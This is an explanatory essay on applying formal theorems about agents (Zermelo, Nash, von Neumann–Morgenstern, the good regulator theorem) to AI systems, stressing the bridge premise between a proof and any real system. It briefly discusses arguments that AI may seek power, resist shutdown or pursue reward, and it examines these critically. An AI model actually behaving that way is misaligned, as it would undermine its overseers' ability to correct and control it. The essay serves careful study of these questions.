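# How formal theorems about agents transfer to claims about AI systems

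## What does a theorem about agents say, and what must be added to apply it?

Decision theory, game theory and reinforcement learning are mathematical studies of agents, meaning things that choose. Economists and philosophers developed the first two mainly with people and firms in mind, while computer scientists developed reinforcement learning to design machines that improve by trial and error. All three contain theorems. A theorem is a proved statement that anything satisfying certain assumptions also satisfies a certain conclusion. Writers on AI often cite these theorems as evidence about what AI systems will do, for instance that they will gather resources or resist being shut down. But the proof does not show that a particular system satisfies the assumptions, so applying the theorem to that system requires separate evidence that it does.

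### Agents, preferences and utility

The word "agent" means different things in different fields. In decision theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), it means an entity, usually an individual person, that is capable of deliberation and action. In game theory, there are several agents. The economist Eric van Damme, in an encyclopedia entry, describes games as models of situations in which several decision makers, each with its own objectives, jointly determine the outcome. Two firms setting their prices would be an example. In reinforcement learning, an agent doesn't have to deliberate. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* defines the agent as whatever learns and selects actions, and the environment as everything else. According to a footnote, engineers call the agent a "controller", and the textbook uses "agent"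 only because that word means something to a wider audience. One of the chapter's examples of an agent is a program that sets the temperature and stirring rate of a vat of bacteria.

A preference is a comparison between two options. A traveller might prefer Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Decision theorists usually assume that her preferences are complete (of any two options, she prefers one or is exactly indifferent) and transitive (if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then she likes C at least as much as A). Utility is a number assigned to each option, with higher numbers for preferred options. If the numbers represent only a ranking, only their order matters, so 0, 1 and 2 for Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff work as well as 0, 1 and 100.

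To learn how much better Bangkok is than Amsterdam for the traveller, we have to ask her about gambles. Suppose she is indifferent between a certain trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and that of Cardiff at 1. The lottery's expected utility, the average of its prizes' utilities weighted by their probabilities, is then 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4, so Bangkok's utility is also 3/4. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary. If we used 1 and 5 instead, Bangkok's utility would be 4, which is still three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a theorem that gives conditions on preferences under which a single set of such utilities fits all her choices between lotteries.

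This construction doesn't require the traveller to calculate anything. The numbers summarise her preferences, and she may not know about them. The Encyclopedia.com entry *Decision Theory* states more generally that rational decision makers act as if they maximise expected utility, but need not do so explicitly. The "as if" is easy to overlook when the agent is a computer, because a computer might literally compute and maximise such a number, or might do nothing of the kind.

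### Rewards, policies and optimality

A reward is a number that a reinforcement learning agent receives after each action. For a program learning chess, the natural choice is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else. Rewards look like utilities, but a decision theorist works out utilities to fit existing preferences, while a designer chooses the rewards first and hopes that training will produce behaviour to match. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives an example of how this can fail. If the designer also rewards capturing enemy pieces, the program might find a way to take pieces even though it loses the game as a result.

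A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. It may involve a long search or just a lookup table, according to the same textbook's opening chapter, *Introduction*. In one of the textbook's examples, a recycling robot collects empty cans in an office, and its battery is either high or low. The robot can search for cans or wait for somebody to bring one, and when its battery is low it can also recharge. The reward is 1 for each can and −3 if the battery runs flat during a search, because someone then has to rescue the robot. "Search when high, recharge when low" is a complete policy for this robot, and it fits in a lookup table with two rows.

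An optimal policy has at least as much expected total reward as every other policy, from every starting state. Which policy is optimal for the robot depends on the sizes of the rewards and the probabilities of the outcomes, so knowing only that "it gets rewards for cans" is not enough to determine its best behaviour. Suppose a search brings in two cans on average, for a reward of 2, and being stranded gives a reward of −3. If a search on a low battery strands the robot half the time, the search's expected reward is 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5, and recharging is better because it gives a reward of 0 and guarantees a full battery. If the search strands the robot only one time in ten, its expected reward rises to 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.5, and searching can become optimal.

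Every finite problem has an optimal policy, but computing it can take too long to be practical. Backgammon has about 10<sup>20</sup> states, and the textbook estimates that solving it exactly would take the fastest computers of its day thousands of years. Programs approximate instead. The textbook's example is Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon, which plays backgammon with exceptional skill even though it may choose badly in a large fraction of all possible positions, because most of those positions never come up against expert opponents. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Barto says the objective is to collect as much reward as possible along the way, not to compute an optimal policy. Very few trained systems have the optimal policies that many theorems are about.

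### The form of an application

A small theorem from decision theory shows how a conditional claim about agents works. For any finite set of options, a utility function represents an agent's ranking exactly when the ranking is complete and transitive. Given such a ranking, we can construct the function by lining the options up from worst to best, letting ties share a place, and numbering the places. A traveller who cannot compare a week of museums with a week of surfing, and is not indifferent between them, has an incomplete ranking, so she is not a counterexample to the theorem. Because the theorem holds in both directions, it also implies that no utility function represents her ranking.

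Logicians call an argument valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound if it is valid and its premises are also true. Every application of a theorem to an AI system is an argument with the same three lines:

1. Theorem: whatever satisfies assumptions A also satisfies conclusion C.
2. Bridge premise: this system satisfies A, under a stated reading of the terms in A.
3. Conclusion: this system satisfies C, under the same reading.

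The argument is valid whatever A and C stand for. The first line is pure mathematics, and a correct proof settles it. The bridge premise is a claim about the world, and only observation of the system or knowledge of how its designers built it can support it. If the bridge premise is false, the argument is unsound and doesn't support its conclusion, though the conclusion might still be true for some other reason.

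The bridge premise and the conclusion must use the same reading of the theorem's terms. An argument that switches readings between them is invalid, though it can look valid. For example, many economists hold that to prefer an option is to choose it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that completeness then holds automatically, because a person who faces two options must end up doing something. Most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice, and people plainly lack some of these judgements. Our undecided traveller therefore satisfies completeness on the economists' reading and violates it on the philosophers'. If the bridge premise relies on the economists' reading, the conclusion is about what she picks and leaves open what she thinks best.

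The word "rational" is similarly ambiguous. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* distinguishes using theories of rational choice to predict and explain what agents do from using them to advise agents on what they should do. A theorem about rational agents can be good advice for a person even if they don't follow it. To predict an AI system's behaviour from the theorem, we must also assume that the system behaves rationally in the theorem's sense.

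### Zermelo's theorem and the chess engine

Chess is a good test case because everyone agrees on the rules and players leave complete records. In 1913 Ernst Zermelo published what historians generally regard as the first formal theorem of game theory. *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory* (Schwalbe and Walker, 1997) includes an English translation of his paper. Zermelo asked whether one could define the value of a chess position objectively, without psychological notions such as the "perfect player", and concluded that one could. The best-known modern form of his result is that either White can force a win, Black can force a win, or each side can force at least a draw.

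Amir and Evstigneev (2016), in *On Zermelo's theorem*, give a short proof. They first note that the game must end, because there are finitely many positions and they treat the third occurrence of a position as an automatic draw. (Under current tournament rules, a player has to claim that draw, and only a fifth occurrence ends the game automatically, but this only makes the longest possible game longer.) White can force a win exactly when White has a first move such that, for every reply, White has a second move such that, for every reply, and so on to the end, White wins. If White cannot force a win, then for every first move by White, Black has a reply such that, for every second move by White, Black has a reply, and so on to the end, White does not win. Black can avoid losing by playing these replies. So either White can force a win or Black can force at least a draw. By the same reasoning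 with the colours exchanged, either Black can force a win or White can force at least a draw. If neither side can force a win, both can therefore force a draw.

This proof doesn't depend on how anyone actually plays. The theorem was true before chess programs existed and would remain true if they all played at random. It also doesn't establish which of the three cases holds. Zermelo remarked that an exact answer would rob chess of its character as a game. The answer is still unknown, and in September 2026 International Business Times' *Elon Musk Reignites Years-Long Feud With Chess.com After Bold Claim* quoted Musk's prediction that chess "will be fully solved one day".

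Zermelo's theorem guarantees that a non-losing strategy exists from any chess position that is not already lost. To conclude that the open-source engine Stockfish never loses from such a position, we must add the bridge premise that Stockfish follows such a strategy, and that premise is false.

The theorem helps to show why. Engine testers commonly play games in pairs, using the same opening position twice with the colours reversed. A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. If *v* is White's score from that opening when both sides play perfectly, a perfect player scores at least *v* with White and at least 1 − *v* with Black. That adds up to at least 1 over the pair, so a perfect player never loses a pair. The Stockfish team reports that version 19, released in 2026, wins more than three times as many pairs as it loses against version 18. This is a large improvement, but version 19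 still loses some pairs, so it does not play perfectly.

Other evidence is less decisive. Stockfish won the 2026 final of the Top Chess Engine Championship, with 41 wins, 36 draws and 23 losses by the count in Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. The losses are weak evidence of imperfect play, because the organisers choose the openings and make many of them lopsided, and even a perfect player can lose from a lost position. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) describes a different test. Swapping White and Black on the board doesn't change the position's value for the player to move, so a perfect evaluator would give both versions the same score. The researchers found that another very strong engine, Leela Chess Zero, violated such constraints, and they ran the same kind of checks on Stockfish. However, an inconsistent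 score does not prove a bad move, since an engine can misjudge a position and still pick the right reply.

The bridge premise is true of some chess-playing programs. Endgame tablebases are databases that store the result of every position with only a few pieces left on the board. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) explains that they play these positions perfectly by looking up the answer, apart from some intricacies over the drawing rules, whereas ordinary engines offer no absolute guarantee on most moves. The argument from Zermelo's theorem is sound for tablebases, and we know this because we know how programmers built them. Dominance over every human player, which Stockfish has, would not be enough to establish the bridge premise.

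### Four ways an application can fail

An attempt to draw a conclusion about a system from a theorem can go wrong in four ways:

1. The proof is wrong.
2. The system does not meet the theorem's assumptions.
3. The theorem's formal terms do not mean what their names suggest.
4. The conclusion that the proof establishes is weaker than the claim people make.

Stockfish illustrates the unmet assumption, and Zermelo's own 1913 paper illustrates a faulty proof. The paper's second result was that a player in a winning position can always force the win in no more moves than the game has positions. Zermelo argued that a longer win would have to repeat a position, and that White could have skipped the moves in between by making its later move the first time. In 1927 the Hungarian mathematician Dénes Kőnig objected that Black might answer differently the first time, so the argument did not prove the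 result. The result was still true, and Schwalbe and Walker recount that Zermelo supplied a new proof in an appendix to Kőnig's paper. László Kalmár soon afterwards showed that the original idea of winning without repetition could also work.

Misleading terms are common in this field because its founders borrowed many words from everyday life. For example, game theorists call agents "self-interested", but Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham explain in *Self-Interested Agents and Utility Theory* that such agents need not care only about themselves. The term means only that an agent has its own preferences about states of the world and acts on them. A nurse who cares about nothing except her patients is self-interested in this sense. A theorem about self-interested agents therefore gives no reason to expect selfishness.

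Writers sometimes claim more than a theorem proves. Schwalbe and Walker quote a 1996 history of game theory that credits Zermelo with showing that the first mover in a finite game has a strategy that cannot lose. MacTutor's *Mathematics and Chess* objects that Zermelo stated no such thing and that there is no reason to assume it is true. For finite games in general, it is false. Suppose one player lays a coin on the table, heads or tails up, and the other then lays down a second coin and wins if the two match. The second player can always match the first coin and win. In chess, White may well have a strategy that cannot lose, but Zermelo's theorem does not rule out that Black can force a win.

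## Can a theorem be judged without its application?

Dénes Kőnig found the gap in Zermelo's 1913 argument by reading it, without observing any chess games. Reading the proof is the right way to find out whether a theorem is true, but judging the paper that contains it also requires checking the definitions and the title, which can be wrong even when the proof is right.

### Axioms that hold under any reading

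In 1899 the mathematician David Hilbert published a new set of axioms for geometry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frege-Hilbert Controversy* quotes a letter he sent that December to the logician Gottlob Frege. Hilbert wrote that his "points" could be any system of things, such as love, law and chimney-sweep, and that if all his axioms held of these things, Pythagoras' theorem would too.

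The axiom that any two points lie together on exactly one line implies that two different lines share at most one point, because two shared points would lie together on two lines. The same proof holds if "point" means an employee and "line" means a committee, so if any two employees sit together on exactly one committee, two different committees share at most one member. If a firm has two employees who never sit on a committee together, the axiom is false of that firm, and the theorem gives us no information about its committees.

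Frege objected to calling a sentence an axiom if its terms could mean anything, because he thought an axiom had to be a truth about definite things. But he could accept the conditional statement about committees and still refuse to call its first half an axiom, so his objection does not affect the proof.

Euclid's geometry shows why mathematicians came to want this freedom. For centuries they regarded it as the theory of actual space. Maddy (2008), in *How Applied Mathematics Became Pure*, describes how they lost that confidence, first because nobody could prove Euclid's postulate about parallel lines from his other assumptions, and finally because observations confirmed Einstein's general theory of relativity, in which physical space is not Euclidean. Mathematicians kept Euclid's theorems by saying that they were true of certain abstract spaces. Maddy, following the philosopher Michael Resnik,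 calls this a "Euclidean rescue". As a result, Euclid's geometry by itself no longer implies anything about physical space.

Einstein's lecture *Geometry and Experience* (1921) is about what we must add to a theorem to apply it. He distinguished "purely axiomatic geometry", in which "point" and "straight line" are empty words, from "practical geometry", which is about measuring rods and other solid bodies. To get the second from the first, we need only add the proposition that solid bodies can be arranged in the same ways as bodies in Euclid's three-dimensional geometry. This is a bridge premise, and experience can refute it. Einstein said he could not have found general relativity without seeing geometry this way. On a rotating disc, rods laid along the rim contract because they are moving lengthwise, while rods laid along the radius do not, so the measured circumference is not π times the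 diameter. Euclid's proofs are still valid, but the rods don't satisfy the added proposition.

Einstein also answered an objection from the French mathematician Henri Poincaré. No real rod is perfectly rigid, since heat and pressure change its length. An experiment therefore tests geometry and the laws of physics together, and one could always keep Euclidean geometry by revising the physics. Einstein agreed in principle, but replied that we can determine a rod's physical condition accurately enough to let it stand in for a rigid one. A bridge premise can likewise be good enough without being exactly true, but someone has to check by measurement that it is.

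### Debreu's economics

Gerard Debreu brought the same attitude to economics. As a student in Paris he had absorbed the methods of Bourbaki, a group of French mathematicians known for their rigour. In 1954 he and Kenneth Arrow proved that a certain kind of idealised economy has an equilibrium, a set of prices at which supply equals demand for every commodity. In his 1959 book *Theory of Value* he wrote that a theory in the strict sense is "logically entirely disconnected from its interpretations".

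*Economic Theory in the Mathematical Mode* (Debreu, 1983) uses the word "commodity" to illustrate a practical benefit of separating a theory's mathematics from its interpretation. Economists had taken a commodity to be a good or service with a delivery date and a place, such as an umbrella in Paris on the first of May. Arrow added an event to the definition, as in an umbrella in Paris on the first of May *if it rains*. In the mathematics, a commodity is only an entry in a list, so every theorem about the old commodities also held for the new ones, and economists gained a theory of uncertainty without having to prove anything again. Debreu also thought that explicit assumptions help people judge whether a theory applies to a given situation.

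Debreu (1991) described an "acid test" for an economic argument, in which all the economic interpretations are removed to see whether the mathematics is still valid on its own. He thought few of the articles published in the leading mathematical economics journals in the late 1930s would have passed. Their arguments relied on what seemed obvious about markets to get from one step to the next.

The programme had critics. Mike Norman Economics' *Lars P. Syll Arrow Debreu and Bourbaki* (2019) contrasts Debreu's sentence with a remark by Boylan and O'Gorman that a formal system needs an interpretation before it can become an empirical science. The remark is correct, and Debreu could agree with it. It means that on its own, his existence theorem is not evidence about any real economy.

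### From the world to the mathematics and back

Suppose a farmer has two rabbits and the population doubles every six months. After two years, or four doublings, we expect 32 rabbits. Nguyen and Frigg (2017), in *Mathematics is not the only language in the book of nature*, use this example to ask how a calculation can tell us about animals. They examine an answer that the philosopher Christopher Pincock named the mapping account. According to this account, we apply mathematics by proposing a mapping between a system and a mathematical structure that preserves the relations we care about. Here each group of rabbits corresponds to a number, and breeding corresponds to doubling. The application succeeds if this correspondence holds, but for the rabbits it holds only until food and space run out.

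Bueno and Colyvan (2011), in *An Inferential Conception of the Application of Mathematics*, break the process into three steps. In *immersion*, we map the real situation to a convenient mathematical structure. In *derivation*, we draw consequences inside the mathematics. In *interpretation*, we map those consequences back to the real situation. Derivation is the only step a mathematician can check without looking at the world.

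Interpreting a mathematical result need not reverse the steps that turned the physical problem into mathematics. An equation for where a cannonball lands may have two solutions, one of them negative, and we throw the negative one away. When Paul Dirac found negative solutions to his equation for the electron, he decided that they did have a physical meaning, which led to the discovery of the positron. The algebra was equally good in both cases, so physicists needed other grounds for deciding whether the negative solutions had a physical meaning.

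Nguyen and Frigg think this account is incomplete, because a mapping connects one structure to another, and a herd of rabbits is not a mathematical structure until somebody describes it as one. There is usually more than one way to do so. Methane has one carbon atom and four hydrogen atoms, each bonded to the carbon. If we treat the atoms as our objects and bonding as the relation between them, we get five objects, four of which connect only to the fifth. If we treat the bonds as our objects and "shares an atom with" as the relation, we get four objects, each of which connects to all the others. Both structures correctly describe the molecule. Bueno and Colyvan admit that they need an "assumed structure" to start from, and suggest that modellers can revise it as they go. Nguyen and Frigg reply that modellers can only revise a structure they already have, so a description in physical terms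 has to come first.

The same problem arises when we say that two AI systems are "playing a game". Suppose two shops set prices using the same language model. The players could be the model (one player), its two running copies, or the two shops. An action could be a single word of output, a price, or a pricing rule for the whole year. Each choice gives a different game, and a theorem can have different consequences for each. There is no bridge premise to test until whoever applies the theorem specifies the players and actions in ordinary engineering terms.

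### A fixed point, an equilibrium and two AI systems

One famous result shows how far a claim about AI can be from the mathematics under it. The mathematics begins in topology, the study of properties that survive continuous stretching and bending. If a continuous function *f* maps every number from 0 to 1 to a number in the same range, then *f*(*x*) = *x* for some *x*, called a fixed point. The difference *f*(*x*) − *x* cannot be negative at *x* = 0 or positive at *x* = 1. Since it changes continuously, it must be zero somewhere in that range.

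In 1941 Shizuo Kakutani proved a more general theorem, whose statement involves no players or payoffs. It concerns a closed, bounded and convex region of ordinary space, in any finite number of dimensions. A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. If a rule assigns to each point of the region a non-empty, convex set of points in the region, and the rule satisfies a continuity condition, then some point belongs to the set assigned to it.

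In a one-page note of 1950, John Nash used Kakutani's theorem to prove that every finite game has at least one Nash equilibrium, as we now call a combination of strategies in which every player is making a best reply to the others. A finite game has a finite number of players, each with a finite list of actions, and players may choose among their actions at random with any probabilities. The possible combinations of all the players' probabilities form a closed, bounded, convex region. The proof assigns to each combination the set of combinations in which every player makes a best reply to what the others were doing in the original one. This set is never empty, because a finite list of actions always has a best one, and it is convex, because a mixture of best replies is also a best reply. Kakutani's theorem then gives a combination that belongs to its own set, which is a Nash equilibrium.

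Matching pennies is a simple example. Two players each show a coin at the same moment. The matcher wins if the coins agree, and the other player wins if they differ. In the only equilibrium, both players show heads exactly half the time. If the second player favoured heads even slightly, the matcher would do best by always showing heads, and the second player would then do better with tails.

Suppose somebody claims that two AI systems trained against each other will settle into a Nash equilibrium. Nash's assumptions are easy to satisfy. Any two systems with a maximum output length have finitely many possible outputs, and the theorem allows any payoffs, so an equilibrium exists. But the theorem doesn't describe training or any other change over time, so it doesn't show that the systems will reach an equilibrium.

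We can watch training fail in matching pennies. Let *x* be twice the matcher's probability of heads, minus 1, so that *x* runs from −1 (always tails) to 1 (always heads). Define *y* in the same way for the other player. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, the matcher's expected payoff works out to *xy* and the other player's to −*xy*. The equilibrium is at *x* = *y* = 0. Many training methods repeatedly nudge a system in whatever direction would raise its payoff fastest. With a step size of 0.1, the matcher's new value is *x* + 0.1*y*, and the other player's is *y* − 0.1*x*. To see whether they are approaching the equilibrium, square the new values and add them:

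(*x* + 0.1*y*)² + (*y* − 0.1*x*)² = 1.01(*x*² + *y*²)

The squared distance from the equilibrium grows by one per cent at every step, so the players spiral outwards and their distance doubles in about 140 steps. A smaller step size slows the spiral but never turns it inwards.

Other methods do better, in a sense. In fictitious play, each player makes a best reply to the other's average behaviour so far. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that in finite two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, these averages approach an equilibrium. Yet in matching pennies the actual choices come in long runs of heads or tails, which an observer could easily exploit. Whether the players have "settled" therefore depends on whether we mean their averages or their individual choices. In 1964 Lloyd Shapley gave a game with three actions per player, similar to rock-paper-scissors but not purely competitive,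 in which even the averages cycle forever. More generally, Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved in 2003 that, in a large class of adjustment rules in which players ignore each other's payoffs, no rule leads to a Nash equilibrium in every game.

Economists had found the same gap with prices. Debreu mentions Herbert Scarf's 1960 examples of economies that have an equilibrium but are unstable when prices adjust to supply and demand. In the 1970s, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Debreu himself explained why such cases are possible. The assumption that every consumer maximises utility barely restricts how total demand responds to prices, so prices can follow nearly any path as they adjust.

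The result also depends on what counts as a "strategy". Nash's proof needs players who can randomise, because otherwise the set of strategies is not convex. Suppose each of our AI systems is a deterministic program, so it always gives the same answer to the same prompt. If two of them play matching pennies once, with a fixed prompt, there are four possible outcomes, and in each one a player would rather have made the other choice. If only these deterministic choices count as strategies, the game has no equilibrium.

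Someone could test the claim that two particular systems have reached an equilibrium by freezing one and training a new opponent against it. If the new opponent wins much more than the old one did, the claim is false. If it doesn't, the claim isn't refuted, though a better-trained opponent might still refute it.

### Definitions have purposes

An obvious objection to keeping theorems and applications so far apart is that mathematicians don't choose their definitions at random. Maddy's example is the abstract group, a central notion in algebra. Arthur Cayley defined it about 20 years after Évariste Galois's work of around 1830, but hardly anyone noticed, because there were too few examples to make the idea useful. It caught on in the 1870s, once mathematicians had found groups in several fields. When they began to study infinite groups, they changed the definition to fit them. Their purposes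 were mathematical, and group theory entered physics only in the 1920s.

In economics, the purposes of theorems came from outside mathematics. Léon Walras, who founded the theory of general equilibrium in the 1870s, wanted to explain prices, and he and his successors saw that the theory would be empty if no equilibrium existed. By 1982 Debreu could list more than 350 publications with existence proofs of this type. A mathematician with no interest in markets would have little reason to want any of them. But Debreu admitted that economists' mathematical training also affects which questions they ask, and that the colleagues who referee their papers and decide on their promotions often share the same tastes.

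The standard reply is that all of this concerns whether a theorem is worth having, not whether it is correct. That is true but incomplete. You can check Kakutani's proof without caring about prices, and finding a use for the theorem does not improve the proof.

When researchers say that they have formalised "power" or "cooperation", they are claiming that a formula captures something people already meant by the word. If that claim is false, the paper is wrong about the thing it set out to study, and not just less interesting, even if the proof is perfect. A reviewer who checks only the proof has not checked this claim, which is the part most readers will remember.

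Interpretations also help mathematicians with their own work. A proof can be valid even if its assumptions contradict one another, and anything can be deduced from contradictory assumptions. Mathematicians usually rule this out by finding an example that satisfies the assumptions, as Hilbert did for geometry by interpreting "points" as pairs of numbers. A concrete case can also expose a bad step in a proof. Anyone who pictures a real opponent across the chessboard will soon think of Kőnig's objection to Zermelo.

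### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. Ashby was a founder of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. People who argue that a capable AI system must contain a model of the world still cite the result, though the theorem is much more modest than its title suggests.

Conant and Ashby consider a system, a regulator that acts in response to the system's state, and an outcome that depends on both the state and the action. They call a regulator optimal if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, as measured by entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. Suppose a regulator sometimes produces outcome A and sometimes outcome B in the same state. It could make the outcome more predictable by always producing whichever of the two is more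 common overall, so it isn't optimal. All the actions an optimal regulator might take in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome. We can then pick one of those actions for each state and drop the rest without changing the outcomes. The regulator's action is now a function of the state, and Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system.

A heater in a room shows how little the theorem requires of a "model". On cold days the room is at 20 degrees with the heater on and 10 with it off. On warm days it is at 30 with the heater on and 20 with it off. The optimal regulator keeps the room at 20 by turning the heater on when it is cold and off when it is warm, and it is reasonable to say that its behaviour reflects the weather. In a cellar so deep that the weather makes no difference, a switch that is permanently off also gives a perfectly predictable temperature. "Always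 off" is still a function of the weather, although a constant one, so this switch is a "model" of the weather in the theorem's sense.

The other words in the title are just as misleading. "Good" means only that the regulator makes the outcome predictable, so a heater that reliably holds a nursery at 45 degrees is a good regulator. "Every" is wrong because Conant and Ashby's formal statement covers only the *simplest* optimal regulators. If the room had two identical heaters, a regulator could toss a coin each cold morning to decide which to use. It would be optimal but not among the simplest, and its action would not be a function of the weather.

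The proof is fine, but "its action is a function of the state" does not imply "it contains a model", in the sense of something the system could use to predict or plan. Some AI systems may well contain such models, but this theorem gives us no reason to think so.

### The renaming test

In his 1976 memo *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, the AI researcher Drew McDermott complained that his colleagues gave their programs names like UNDERSTAND and GOAL. A researcher who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND has assumed what he was supposed to show. McDermott advised the researcher to call it G0034 and see whether he could still convince anyone that it understood something, or to name it after what it does, for instance NODE-NET-INTERSECTION-FINDER.

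Turner (2024), in *Dreams of AI alignment*, quotes this advice at length and applies it to terms used in AI safety, including "reward", "optimal", "utility", "agent" and "power-seeking". Turner had co-written theorems about power-seeking, in which "power" means, roughly, how much reward an agent could obtain from a state, averaged over many possible reward functions. Turner reports having wasted about 3,000 hours because of such "word games".

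People often argue that reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise reward, so a system trained this way will want reward. To test this argument, we can replace "reward" with McDermott's label and describe the training plainly. The argument is then that the procedure adjusts a program so that outputs followed by a high G0034 become more frequent, so the program will want a high G0034. The conclusion could still be true of some systems, but the premise no longer seems to support it. We would need evidence about what the training does to the program's goals, if it has any. The word "equilibrium" can mislead in the same way, because it suggests a ball at rest in the bottom of a bowl. If we say "pair of mutual best replies" instead, it no longer sounds obvious that two learning systems should end up there.

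Several commenters on Turner's post thought its complaint was aimed at the wrong target. One said that they use "expectation" to mean a weighted average, not a feeling of anticipation, and didn't want to add a disclaimer each time they used the word. They suggested challenging arguments instead of word choice. If a loaded term leads someone to a false step, they would unpack the term and show them the step, but until then they would assume the person isn't confused. Another commenter found Turner's long substitute phrases hard to follow, and preferred to ask for a typical example and test the argument on it.

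Turner answered that loaded wording is evidence of bad reasoning, though not proof of it. Turner reported usually noticing the words first, then talking to the person and finding mistakes that mirrored the words. Turner also worried that newcomers pick up the vocabulary before they can recognize how it can mislead.

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra has argued that, without special precautions, systems trained on human feedback may come to pursue reward or something that goes along with it. Turner thought that her reasoning depended on the word "reward". A commenter replied that the argument would still stand if "thing that resulted in reinforcement" replaced the word throughout. The commenter was using the same renaming test but reached the opposite conclusion, which suggests that the two sides disagree less about method than they seem to. Renaming shows where an argument may be missing a premise,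 but we still have to find out whether somebody can supply it. It can also make a good argument look weaker than it is, because a neutral label removes a word's helpful associations along with its misleading ones.

### What a computer can check

Proof assistants such as Isabelle and Lean can now carry out Debreu's acid test mechanically. A person or an AI system writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof in a formal language, and a small program checks every step. The program doesn't use the meanings of the names, so it would still accept the proof if "utility" were replaced with G0034 throughout. If it accepts a proof, the conclusion almost certainly follows from the assumptions.

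Researchers have formalised several classic theorems about choice in proof assistants. Tobias Nipkow used Isabelle to formalise two proofs of Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about the limits of voting rules, and reported gaps in the literature that the work had exposed. Julian Parsert and Cezary Kaliszyk also used Isabelle to formalise von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theorem in 2018.

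A proof checker does not verify that the formal statement is the one its author had in mind. Suppose someone formalising Nash's theorem mistakenly defines equilibrium so that players consider switching only to actions they already use some of the time. If both players in matching pennies always show heads, neither has another action to switch to, so the pair counts as an equilibrium. The same is true of any fixed choices in any game, so "Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium" now has a one-line proof. The checker will accept it, even though the theorem is worthless. Only a person who reads the definition and knows what an equilibrium is supposed to be will notice the mistake.

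Slips of this kind are common. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) examined a widely used collection of competition problems that researchers had translated into Lean to test AI provers, and found that more than half of the formal statements did not match the English problems. These were school-level problems about numbers and equations, and everybody agrees on what they are meant to say. People do not agree on what "agent", "goal" or "power" means, so it is harder even to say what would count as a faithful translation.

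A faithful statement and a checked proof don't establish the bridge premise that an AI system meets the theorem's assumptions. We cannot learn from Parsert and Kaliszyk's work whether a chatbot's preferences obey von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, or whether it has preferences at all.

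## Do utility theorems show that advanced AI will maximise expected utility?

A well-known argument that any sufficiently advanced AI will maximise expected utility uses von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which Parsert and Kaliszyk formalised. The theorem is about agents whose preferences obey four axioms, so to apply it to AI we need a reason to expect that an advanced system's preferences will obey them. Even then, we may learn less about the system's behaviour from the conclusion than it seems.

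### The four axioms

A lottery assigns a probability to each outcome in a finite list, and a certain outcome counts as a lottery with probability 1. If X and Y are lotteries, the mixture *p*X + (1 − *p*)Y gives X with probability *p* and Y otherwise. An agent weakly prefers X to Y if it likes X at least as much as Y. It strictly prefers X if, in addition, it does not like Y at least as much as X. The axioms are:

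1. Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent weakly prefers at least one to the other.
2. Transitivity: if it weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it weakly prefers X to Z.
3. Independence: if it strictly prefers X to Y, it strictly prefers *p*X + (1 − *p*)Z to *p*Y + (1 − *p*)Z, for every lottery Z and every *p* strictly between 0 and 1.
4. Continuity: if it strictly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is strictly better than Y, and some other mixture of X and Z is strictly worse than Y.

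According to the theorem, an agent's preferences obey all four axioms exactly when some function *u* assigns each outcome a number such that the agent weakly prefers X to Y if and only if X's expected utility is at least as high as Y's. If *u* works, so does *au* + *b* for any positive *a* and any *b*, and no other function does. These functions differ only in scale and zero point, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do.

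The proof builds *u* by the method that gave Bangkok a utility of 3/4. It starts with the best and worst outcomes on the list and assumes that the agent isn't indifferent between them. For each outcome *x*, the axioms guarantee exactly one probability at which the agent is indifferent between *x* and a gamble that gives the best outcome with that probability and the worst otherwise. That probability is *u*(*x*). Independence lets us replace every prize in a lottery with its matching gamble without changing how much the agent values the lottery. The lottery then amounts to one gamble between the best and worst outcomes, and the chance of getting the best outcome equals the lottery's expected utility. The agent prefers a higher chance of the best outcome, so it ranks lotteries by expected utility.

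A utility function describes an agent's preferences compactly. Ten outcomes form 45 pairs and infinitely many lotteries, but ten utilities are enough to determine the agent's preferences among all of them. The theorem doesn't restrict what those utilities are, so an agent that prefers stubbing its toe to going on holiday can still obey all four axioms.

People often violate the axioms. In an example by the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second pair of options is the first pair with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from each option. The independence axiom implies that removing it should not reverse the preference, so no utility function fits both choices.

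### A money pump

The usual argument for the axioms is that anyone who violates them can lose money for nothing. Suppose an agent prefers a banana to an apple, a cherry to a banana and an apple to a cherry, and would pay a dollar each time to swap a fruit for one it prefers. It starts with an apple. A trader sells it a banana for the apple and a dollar, then a cherry for the banana and a dollar, then the original apple for the cherry and a dollar. The agent approved of every trade, but it now has the same apple and three dollars less.

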